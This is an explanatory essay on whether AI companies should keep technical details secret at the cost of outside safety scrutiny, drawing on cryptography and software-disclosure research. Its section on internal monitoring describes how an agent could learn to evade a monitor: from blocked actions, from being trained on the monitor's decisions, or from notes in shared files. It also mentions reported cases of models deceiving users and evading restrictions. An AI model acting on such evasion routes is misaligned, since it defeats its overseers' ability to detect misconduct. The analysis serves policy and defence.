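# Should AI developers withhold technical details for security at the cost of outside safety scrutiny?

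## What do AI developers keep secret, from whom, and why?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek train large AI models and offer them to the public, businesses and governments. The larger American companies usually publish documentation with a new model, often called a "system card" or "model card", that describes what the model can do, which risks the company tested for and what the tests found. They also withhold a lot of information, some for commercial reasons, as companies in any industry do, and some for security, because certain technical details would help people misuse, steal or copy a model.

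Outsiders need some of the same details to check developers' safety claims, which are statements that a model or a practice keeps a given risk below a given level. A company might claim, for instance, that its newest model gives a novice no serious help in making a biological weapon. To check that claim, outsiders have to know how the company tested the model, how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous answers, and how well the safeguards (measures meant to stop harmful use of a deployed model) worked. An attacker could use some of that information to find weak spots.

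### The details at stake

Developers face a separate decision about each of at least ten kinds of detail.

- Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it. Some companies publish their weights; others guard them as their most valuable asset.
- Size and architecture are the number of weights and the way the designers arranged the parts of the model.
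- Training data is the text, code, images and other material from which the model learned. Its origins matter too: web pages, licensed archives, paid human writers, the output of other models.
- Training methods are the recipe, meaning the stages of training, the goal the developer set at each stage and the many small tricks that make the process work.
- Compute is the amount of calculation that went into training, which developers count in arithmetic operations or in chips and weeks.
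- Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Some developers hide the full trace from users and show a summary.
- Safeguard design covers how trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring work, and at what point each of them steps in.
- Internal monitoring is the watch a company keeps on its own use of its models, for example on AI agents that write code on its systems.
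- Test sets and full test results are the questions, transcripts and scoring rules behind the summary figures in a system card. Test questions have their own reason for privacy, since a model that met them in training can score well without the ability in question.
- Incident records are a company's accounts of what has gone wrong. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, mention cases in which models tried to deceive users, evade restrictions or get into other computer systems.

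A thief with the weights has the whole model. A reader who learns how much compute went into it has one number.

### Three reasons for silence

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they make public. Some of the companies explained what they left out, and these explanations make up much of what companies have said on record about their reasons for secrecy. Google cited security for withholding information about its training data, saying that disclosure could invite data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material where a developer is likely to collect it, to corrupt the model trained on it. A similar reason applies to safeguards, because someone who knows a filter's rules can try to word requests to get around them.

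On 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic gave the same reply, that the information was proprietary and kept private to protect the company's competitive advantage and intellectual property. David Robusto, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said in Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models* that competitors can use even small disclosures. He added that full documentation takes time and that models change quickly. Wan and colleagues suspect that developers also worry about lawsuits, a reason companies are unlikely to volunteer. Developers face copyright suits over training data, and a published account of a model's risks could help future plaintiffs.

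The third reason for secrecy is to avoid speeding up AI development. A training method that saves a year of work can save it for every developer who reads about it, including careless ones. Someone who thinks the field already moves too fast could withhold the method for that reason alone, even with no profit at stake. Google and Anthropic don't give this reason in the answers that Wan and colleagues report. Concern about pace can also be a reason to publish. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and proposed that developers use it to set limits on their own progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's curve and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

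### Five audiences

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Anything a developer publishes therefore also reaches its rivals and any attackers who read it.

Outsiders' access to information about a model depends on who they are. Independent researchers mostly have black-box access, meaning they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, unless the developer has published the weights or made a special arrangement. Contracted evaluators test models under agreements that can give them more access but also limit what they publish. A few now work inside companies as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. Governments can receive information in confidence, and in some places the law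 entitles them to it.

The three reasons apply more strongly to some of these audiences than to others, so a company can be right to withhold a detail from the public but wrong to withhold it from an auditor. Fear of misuse is a reason to keep a working attack on a safeguard from the public, but a weak reason to keep it from a government biosecurity expert. Fear of rivals is a reason not to publish a training recipe, and perhaps not to show it to an evaluator who also works for a competitor, but a weak reason to withhold it from a regulator who can keep it confidential. When a developer cites "security" or "trade secrets", outsiders therefore also need to know whom it means to keep out.

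### GPT-2 and GPT-4

Two decisions by OpenAI set the pattern. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations with it. It published a paper on the method and a small version of the model, followed by larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model of 1.5 billion weights, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had used the public method to train their own copy, which they released about six months after OpenAI's announcement.

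When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method as well. The technical report included test scores and a long discussion of risks, but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, without saying which reason applied to which detail. It said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-2 had been temporary and had one stated purpose, but it set no end date for its secrecy about GPT-4. Readers could not tell how much of that secrecy was for safety.

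### How much developers disclose now

The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of what developers disclose. Wan and colleagues gave each company one point for each of 100 questions it answered adequately in public, and the average score was 40.69. The top three, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

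| Subject of the questions | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data (size, languages, subject matter) | 15% |
| How people use the model | 25% |
| Compute, including energy and water | 26% |
| Impact after release | 29% |
| How the developer acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Safeguards added in training | 37% |
| Basic information about the model | 38% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
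| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Release process | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

The average score was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the drop since 2024 overstates how much disclosure declined. Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions for 2025, leaving only nine unchanged and making several stricter. They also scored some secretive companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and companies that prepare their own reports score about twice as high as the rest. Still, some companies clearly became less open. In 2024 OpenAI named the company whose computers it trained on and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025.

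The rows on risks and safeguards matter most for checking safety claims, but companies published little detail behind them. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat such a test. Only three companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published any measurement of whether their safeguards work, and others could not reproduce any of these measurements from what was published. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

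Developers that publish their models' weights can still be secretive about other details. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released weights, and all scored in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the recipe for its training data. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 models, nine of which had results at or before launch. The companies may have run tests in private. A developer that lets anyone download its model can hardly be withholding details of its training data to prevent theft, so commercial or legal caution, or simple neglect, seems a likelier reason for that secrecy.

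The index describes models that were current in May 2025, and the leading American companies have disclosed a little more since. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored zero on compute in that edition. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how it allocates its compute, how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. In introducing the figures, the company admitted that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs.

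### The case on each side

Google made the fullest case for withholding that Wan and colleagues quote when it explained why it would not state its training compute. It argued that a reader could combine this figure, which may look harmless alone, with the number of weights, the architecture and a summary of the training data to work out much of the company's approach. Competitors would then gain trade secrets, and "bad actors" might find vulnerabilities through reverse engineering. On this view, a developer has to judge each disclosure together with everything already public, and err towards caution because it can't take back what it publishes. The argument that disclosures add up is a serious one, but in that passage Google names no attack that a compute figure would make possible, and it lists trade secrets first.

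Advocates of disclosure point out that developers judge their own work. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. For those weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested its model for dangerous abilities. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Cotra, who works with the nonprofit evaluator METR, adds that outside scientists have different incentives from company staff, because a catastrophe would harm them too and they gain much less from speed. They cannot usefully help set safety standards while the companies hold nearly all the evidence. Published evidence also lets readers judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for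 a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra does accept redactions (passages removed before publication) to protect intellectual property, and METR kept its own prompts and code out of a recent investigation report.

Both cases assume that more scrutiny means some loss of security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, accepts this trade-off in principle but argues that AI companies do not yet face it. It says they are "not at the Pareto frontier", the point beyond which one good can increase only by reducing another, so they could disclose more with little or no loss of security. The report argues that developers can publish general facts about a model's risks, especially where researchers have already demonstrated the same risks in other models. It says specific vulnerabilities need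 more care, with advance notice to those who can repair them. It rejects "security through obscurity", which relies on attackers not knowing how a system works, as a strategy for AI. On trade secrets, it proposes that companies publish what their competitors already know and give more sensitive material to a government that can keep it safe.

Bommasani and colleagues present this as a firm belief, not a measurement. The index gives it some support, since eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft, where one might expect secrecy. Wan and colleagues judge that disclosure at that level of generality does little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both withhold other details, Google partly on security grounds. This support is not independent, because Rishi Bommasani was a lead author of both works. IBM's 95 points show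 that a company can answer almost every question and stay in business, but IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a rival at the frontier would learn little from how it was made. The developers whose models probably took the most compute have more to lose from disclosure, and they were the most secretive about how much compute they used.

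## Does hiding how a system works make it safer?

The rule against security through obscurity comes from cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, which showed how easily a codebreaker could read most ciphers of his day and listed six requirements for a military cipher. Gantmann and Akhawe reprint an English translation in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. Kerckhoffs is famous for the requirement that a system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". All the protection has to come from the key, a short piece of secret information shared by the sender and receiver.

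Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designers. An army that follows it can still keep its cipher machines locked up, but it must assume the enemy knows how they work when it judges whether its messages are safe.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon built the same assumption into a mathematical theory in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* treats a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each possible key. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole family but does not know which key the sender chose. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and thought it realistic in the long run because an enemy will probably find out the system. Under this assumption, a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, since anyone who knows how it works can reverse it.

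Codebreakers often don't know which cipher they face, but Shannon pointed out that they can treat the type of cipher as part of the key and give each type a probability. Hiding the design then adds little security. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, about 3 × 10^38. If an attacker can list a thousand equally plausible designs, hiding the choice multiplies the possibilities by a thousand, about the same as adding ten bits to the key.

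A large number of keys doesn't make a badly designed cipher secure, though. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10^26 keys, yet Shannon estimated that around 30 letters of an enciphered English message are enough to determine the solution, because English has so many regular patterns. Someone has to study the design to find a weakness like that.

### Why a key is a better secret than a design

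A key is small enough to guard and easy to replace. Kerckhoffs wanted correspondents to be able to memorise the key and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe think people often forget this requirement.

Losing a key also does limited damage. Peter Swire, a law professor who had recently been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, gives a hypothetical example in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). Bob leaves his private key on his desk, and a thief who finds it can read Bob's messages but is no closer to reading Alice's, although both use the same published system.

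A system's engineers know its design, every copy sold contains it, and replacing it can take years. If the system's safety depends on keeping that design secret, a leak exposes all of its users at once. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) draws a general rule for security that every secret is a point where a system can fail, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

### What happened to open and secret designs

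Public competitions put this rule into practice. In August 1998 the US standards agency, NIST, announced 15 candidates for a new encryption standard and invited the world's cryptographers to find faults in them. It used their analyses to cut the field to five, which then went through a second, deeper review. The winner, a Belgian design called Rijndael, became the Advanced Encryption Standard and now protects a large part of the world's internet traffic.

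Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, review this history for lessons about AI. They point out that NIST requires a full public description of every candidate, even though companies may later use the winner inside products whose wider design they keep secret. Openness also helps researchers find weak candidates before they become standards. One of their examples is SIKE, a leading candidate for a later standard until researchers published an attack on its underlying method.

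In November 2026 Anthropic shared with outside cryptographers a new quantum attack, found with its AI, on the kind of mathematical problem that underlies several of NIST's newest standards. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reported that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the standards, vastly more than older attacks need. The reviewers expect the attack to improve, and they advise organisations to build systems that can switch quickly from one scheme to another. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. The reviewers could assess the attack that quickly because they had access to both the attack and the standards.

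Years of public study don't guarantee that a cipher will stay safe. In December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

Secrecy both helped and hurt the security of Germany's Enigma machine. By Swire's account, the Allies could make progress on the daily keys only after spies had obtained details of the machine, so secrecy did delay them. Once they knew the system, they could exploit its odd rules. One rule forbade operators to swap a letter with its neighbour in the alphabet at an important stage, because such swaps seemed too easy to guess. This left the codebreakers with fewer combinations to test. Outside reviewers are good at catching such mistakes, but few of them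 see a secret system.

The locksmith trade knew about a weakness in some mechanical locks but kept it secret. In many buildings, each lock opens with both its own key and a master key that fits every door. In January 2003, the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to make the master key from one ordinary key and the lock it opens. The attacker cuts a copy that differs from the ordinary key at one position, tries it in the lock, files that position a little deeper and tries again. If the lock opens at a new depth, that depth is the master key's cut for that position. The attacker repeats this for each position. With six positions and ten depths, this takes at most 54 tries, out of a million possible keys.

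Locksmiths sent Blaze angry messages saying it was irresponsible to publish the method. According to eWeek's *To Tell or Not to Tell*, both locksmiths and criminals had known it for decades. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls a thief who made a master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole jewels worth about $1.5 million. The locksmiths' silence mainly kept the method from their customers, who might otherwise have bought better locks.

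These cases favour openness, but they are a biased sample because nobody writes up secret designs that never failed. Hall and colleagues admit that much of the security field's experience survives as folklore, with few written records. They also repeat Schneier's warning that publishing software helps only if people study it and its makers fix the faults promptly. NIST's competitions attracted experts who were eager to break each other's work, but most published designs get far less attention.

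### When secrecy works

Soldiers have good reasons to hide their defences, and Swire tried to explain how they and the cryptographers could both be right. He imagines a pit hidden under leaves on the path to a house. Hiding the pit works as long as each attack is like a first attack. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or sees the fall will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is.

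That depends on how many attacks the system faces, how much attackers learn from each one, and whether they communicate with each other. Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, restates that computer security is often set apart by high levels of all three. Secrecy can protect a system well when attacks are few, teach the attacker little and stay unknown to other attackers. By contrast, a hacker can easily probe a firewall, which screens the traffic entering a network, thousands of times, see which probes get through and post the results online.

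Defenders can sometimes make attackers start over by changing what was hidden. In Swire's story, the owner fills in old pits and digs new ones at random, so that an old map is useless. Changing a cipher's key has the same effect. Swire also suggests that companies could ship software in many slightly different versions, though he warns that this could cause new bugs.

A hidden camera, unlike a pit, can work without revealing itself. Burglars may learn nothing about it even after a hundred break-ins, as long as the owner doesn't publish the pictures. Swire therefore thinks surveillance can stay secret on computer networks as it does elsewhere. His historical example is the Zimmermann telegram of the First World War, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. British intelligence deciphered it and then made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government,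 so that Germany would keep using the broken code.

In his 2004 article, as summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire also considered how much disclosure helps defenders. (The security engineer Ross Anderson had argued that, in an idealised case, openness helps attack and defence equally.) An army gains little by publicising a weakness because it knows its defenders and can order them to fix it, but the maker of mass-market software has to reach millions of strangers and can hardly do so without attackers hearing too.

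Professional hackers disliked the model. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Dave Aitel objected that attackers usually find weaknesses by studying their own copy of a program, as often as they like, before they go near a target, so counting attacks on the target misses most of the work. He also complained that nobody could test the model and that it never defined "effective". Adam Shostack added in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the blog Shostack + Friends, that defenders will find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and will make bad decisions if they guess too low. Swire agreed that this was often hard to estimate, and named surveillance as the one clear case for secrecy. People can use the model to ask sensible questions about a secret, but not to measure the secret's value.

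### Secrecy as an extra layer

A defender can also add secrecy to a defence that would hold without it. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out how it operates. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it gives owners a false sense of security and keeps out the people who would find the faults.

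Even a little secrecy can stop unskilled attackers. Swire describes "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions and give up when a step fails, while an expert would find a way around the problem. Secrecy offers less protection against unskilled attackers if they can hand the problem to a capable AI agent.

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) modelled attackers that vary each attempt or learn from earlier ones. He found that small increases in the number or quality of defences can compensate for exponential increases in the scale of attack. For example, if a system has three layers that fail independently and each lets through one attempt in a hundred, one attempt in a million gets past all three. A fourth layer of the same quality would offset a hundredfold increase in attempts.

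If attackers can see which layer stopped them and keep whatever worked against the earlier ones, they need only about a hundred tries for each layer, or 300 in all. Blaze's lock failed this way because it let the attacker test one position at a time. A defender may therefore gain more by hiding the result of each attempt than by hiding the number of layers.

### How far the lesson carries over to AI

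Hall and colleagues want AI developers to adopt three habits from computer security. Developers should state precisely which threats a system protects against and which it doesn't. They should welcome outsiders who look for flaws, and agree with them on how to report a flaw privately before publishing it. They should also support checks that the public can rely on without understanding the technology, the way people rely on a bank's encryption.

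The three authors also see differences between AI and computer security. Security engineers can usually publish a system's design without publishing its users' data, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may contain private material. It is also less clear who should be warned about a flaw in a model. If a model repeats private text from its training data, the developer, the owner of the text and the people it describes may all have a claim to know. Finally, a published measure of good behaviour can become a target that people learn to game, and the authors know of no good parallel in security research.

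The analogy with cryptography is weaker for AI safeguards than for transparency in general. A cipher's designers can state exactly what security they claim, for instance that nobody without the key can read a message in fewer than a certain number of operations. They may not be able to prove the claim, but they can tie it to a mathematical problem that experts have tried to solve for decades. AI developers train safeguards on examples, and nobody can define every harmful request in mathematical terms, let alone prove that a model will refuse them all. A developer who follows Kerckhoffs and assumes that attackers know how the system works may find that no part of the defence is certain to hold.

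This gives developers a better argument for secrecy than cipher designers have. Swire notes that in the early twentieth century, Europe's best codebreakers could read other countries' diplomatic messages fairly easily. When defenders have no stronger design to switch to, publishing a weakness helps only attackers. If AI safeguards are in a similar state, a developer has good reason to keep quiet about a flaw it can't yet fix.

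But attackers can find such flaws without any help from the developer. Anyone with an account can send a public chatbot one rewording of a request after another, and a program can write the rewordings. The problem is worse for models with published weights, because attackers have their own copy, as in Aitel's objection, and the developer never sees their attempts.

A trained refusal also has no key to change. The behaviour comes from weights that all users of the model share, so a trick that works for one user will probably work for others until the developer alters the model. Developers can put replaceable parts around the model, such as separate filters and the thresholds at which they block a request. They could vary these unpredictably, like the moving pits, though this would puzzle honest users. Private test questions are more like a key, because a developer can publish its testing method,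 hide the questions and write new ones if they leak.

Weaknesses in AI models can also take longer to fix than software bugs. A software company can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but an AI developer may have to retrain a model to remove a weakness, and the retraining can change its behaviour elsewhere. Hall and colleagues mention AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity, where weaknesses are also hard to fix, may be a better comparison than computer security. Slow repair is a good reason to wait longer before publishing a working attack, but not to hide what a safeguard is for or how well it did in tests.

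### A chatbot's filter and a company's internal monitoring

A filter that blocks questions about making dangerous pathogens on a public chatbot meets none of Swire's three conditions. Each attempt takes little effort, attackers can see from each reply whether it worked, and people can post successful wordings for everyone else to copy. Keeping the filter's rules secret therefore gives a developer little protection when thousands of people can test the filter every day.

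Unlike the makers of ordinary software, the developer runs the filter on its own computers, so it can log attempts to get past the filter, slow them down and close accounts. It can also give the same plain refusal whichever layer blocked the request, so that attackers learn less from each try. The exact thresholds and any attacks that still work are worth hiding for a while. Hiding the filter's existence or the subjects it covers achieves very little, because a few questions will reveal both.

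Secrecy is more useful for internal monitoring, because few outsiders can make even one attempt to evade it. Suppose a company uses a second AI model to read its coding agents' logs and report suspicious sessions to staff. The monitor might have to catch a dishonest employee, an intruder with a stolen password or a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If the reports go to staff without alerting the person or agent being monitored, the monitor works like the hidden camera, and an agent that starts each session without memory of the last can't learn from having set off an alarm.

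The company can easily undermine these conditions. A monitor that blocks an action shows the agent where the limit is, and training the agent on the monitor's decisions could teach it to avoid detection. Agents that write to shared files could pass on what they find. A public description of the monitor could also reach a later model through its training data, a route Swire had no reason to consider in 2001. The company therefore has a security reason to keep the monitor's triggers from the public, and it loses little help by doing so because its own staff would repair the monitor.

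But even if security justifies secrecy, someone may still need to check the monitor. Writing about Carnivore, the US government's e-mail wiretap system, Swire concluded that better security alone probably couldn't justify openness, but that there might be other reasons for it. Among the general benefits of openness, he lists checking that a system's owner obeys the law. He also expected organisations that face no market test to hide more than is good for society. A company's internal monitoring faces no such test, because customers never see it and so can't take their business elsewhere if it is poor. If the monitor raises no alarms, the agents may be behaving well or the monitor may be failing to detect their misbehaviour. The company could let an outside tester plant attacks in the logs, then publish the share that the monitor caught without revealing how it detected them.

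## Does disclosing flaws help attackers more than defenders?

People who study a published design may report its flaws or exploit them. In 2002 the security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He was addressing a dispute over open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Its supporters said that many readers would soon find every bug, while companies that kept their code secret replied that attackers would be among the readers.

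### Anderson's model

The model comes from research on software reliability. Testers tend to find the most obvious bugs first, so the remaining bugs are rarer and take longer to find. After t hours of testing and repair, further testing finds bugs at a rate of roughly K/t, so doubling the testing time halves the rate. K depends on how good the code was to begin with.

Progress is slow because bugs differ so much. If testers come across a particular bug at an average rate of ε per hour, the chance that they still haven't seen it after t hours is e^(−εt), which soon becomes tiny for a common bug but stays high for a rare one. Anderson sketched a proof in a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. In a large, well-tested program, the number of bugs with rates near ε is proportional to K/ε. As many bugs turn up once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as once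 in 10,000 to 100,000. Adding up what all of them contribute to the rate gives

∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

In this model, an attacker is one more tester. If K is 1 and defenders have tested a program for 10,000 hours with access to its code, an attacker who also has the code will need about 10,000 hours, on average, to find a flaw the defenders missed.

Now suppose the company hides the code from everybody, which makes each flaw five times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of three to five times for mature software.) In 10,000 hours, the defenders find only as many flaws as they would have found in 2,000 hours with the code, so more flaws remain. An attacker with the code could find one of these in 2,000 hours. Without it, the attacker needs five times as long, so the search again takes 10,000 hours.

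| Who can see the code | Defenders' testing, in hours' worth of work with the code | Attacker's average wait for a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Nobody | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |

Anderson's theorem that openness doesn't matter holds only under ideal conditions, though some readers took him to mean that it never matters. The program must have many flaws that are independent of each other, testers must find them at random, and programmers must fix each one at once. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Governments that sold mobile phone licences under slightly different rules raised hugely different sums because real conditions weren't ideal.

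### When the developer's staff can see everything

An AI company that withholds details is closer to the case in the table's last row. Its staff can see the weights, the training data and the filters whatever the company publishes, so secrecy slows only attackers and outside defenders.

Anderson's formula extends to this case. Suppose staff test for I hours and outside defenders for O hours, and secrecy makes all outsiders, including attackers, λ times slower. With K at 1, an attacker waits I + O hours for a flaw if the company discloses everything, and λI + O hours if it doesn't. With 10,000 hours of defensive testing and a λ of 5, secrecy lengthens the attacker's wait from 10,000 hours to 46,000 if staff do nine-tenths of the testing, but only to 14,000 if outsiders do nine-tenths.

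On these assumptions, secrecy always helps at least a little. Disclosure can still be better overall if it attracts more outside testers or makes the company fix more of the flaws they find. To make up for the lost secrecy, disclosure has to attract more than 4,000 extra hours of outside testing when staff work 1,000 hours, and more than 36,000 when they work 9,000.

Anderson had reasons to think outside testers matter more than their testing hours alone would indicate. Even when a program seems reliable after one person has tested it at length, a second person with different habits may quickly find new bugs. He also thought evaluators paid by a product's maker were often far worse at finding flaws than the people who attack the product after its release.

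Outside testing does not make software safer, however, unless the company fixes the flaws that testers find. One study that Anderson cites found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. His own team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent that time arguing about which department was to blame.

Large numbers of rare flaws give attackers a further advantage. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which turns up once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who search for a million hours have only about a one in a thousand chance of already having found that flaw.

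### What happens after someone publishes a flaw

Attackers can search a published design for flaws, and disclosing a flaw saves them that search. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured how attackers respond to disclosure. They used records from 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to attract attacks, over nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They matched the traffic to 328 software flaws, some still secret at the time, some public without a patch and some public with one.

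They compared flaws that had become public with flaws that were still secret, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day and that a patch for an already public flaw removed 0.48. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks and patches added 0.17. Publication increased attacks under both methods, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Only 44 of the flaws drew any attacks, and nearly all of the 0.74 comes from the first three of eight comparisons.

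Patches also gave attackers information. When a flaw was disclosed with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days without one. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and many users are slow to install the patch.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that researchers published in full with flaws they disclosed only to a limited group. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the target systems. But according to a course summary from Temple University, the total number of attacks stayed the same because attackers also lost interest sooner.

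Publishing a flaw also prompts the vendor to fix it sooner, a benefit that honeypots can't measure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, found that once a flaw was public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models a public body that decides how long a company gets to fix a flaw before it is published. In the model, a limited delay is better than permanent secrecy or instant publication, because the company needs time to write a patch and a deadline to make it do so. Coordinated disclosure follows this approach, with the finder telling the company first and publishing the flaw after allowing time for a repair.

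### Is it worth looking for flaws?

Eric Rescorla, another security engineer, doubted that routine flaw-hunting did any good at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, considers a researcher who finds a new flaw and can either disclose it or keep quiet. Disclosure leads to attacks on people who haven't installed the patch, at a cost he calls C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all. But if criminals find the same flaw, they will exploit it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, and C_pub will follow once the news gets out. With p as the chance that criminals find it, disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

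p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

p has to be above 91% if secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, and above 50% if they do the same amount.

To estimate p, Rescorla used published flaws from a US government database. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, he found no clear evidence that people were discovering fewer flaws as the software aged. This suggested that the supply of flaws was very large, so two people would rarely find the same one. He also pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, in a way he knew would exaggerate any decline. The curve he fitted to them implies a 22% chance that someone will find a given flaw within a year.

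At that rate, somebody eventually finds nearly every flaw, which should favour disclosure. Rescorla replied that future damage matters less than the same damage today. If people discount future damage by 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if a flaw does at least 12% more damage when criminals find it first than when an honest researcher does. He thought this unlikely, since secret attacks are usually discovered within about a month.

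His calculation leaves out the pressure that publication puts on companies. He said there was no good evidence for this effect, and the study of patch releases appeared several years later. He also assumed that a company announces a flaw when it releases the patch. He noted that the result would change if companies fixed flaws without announcing them, though attackers might still work out the flaw from the patch.

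Ozment and Schechter answered him in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on a single system. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each flaw through the source code to find when it had entered. People reported 140 flaws over seven and a half years, and 87 of these had been there from the start of the study. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two-thirds of the original flaws had been found by the end.

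It still took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws that people reported. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't tell how hard anyone had looked, so a drop in reports might partly reflect a loss of interest. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both became more secure with age, although newer developers weren't necessarily writing safer code. Finding and fixing flaws does seem to make well-maintained software more secure, but it takes many years.

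### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies in 2017 measured the rediscovery rate, the share of known but unpublished flaws that someone else finds independently within a given time. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of 207 exploits, which are working attacks on particular flaws. They estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average.

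Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in products such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. Between 15% and 20% of the flaws were found independently at least twice within a year.

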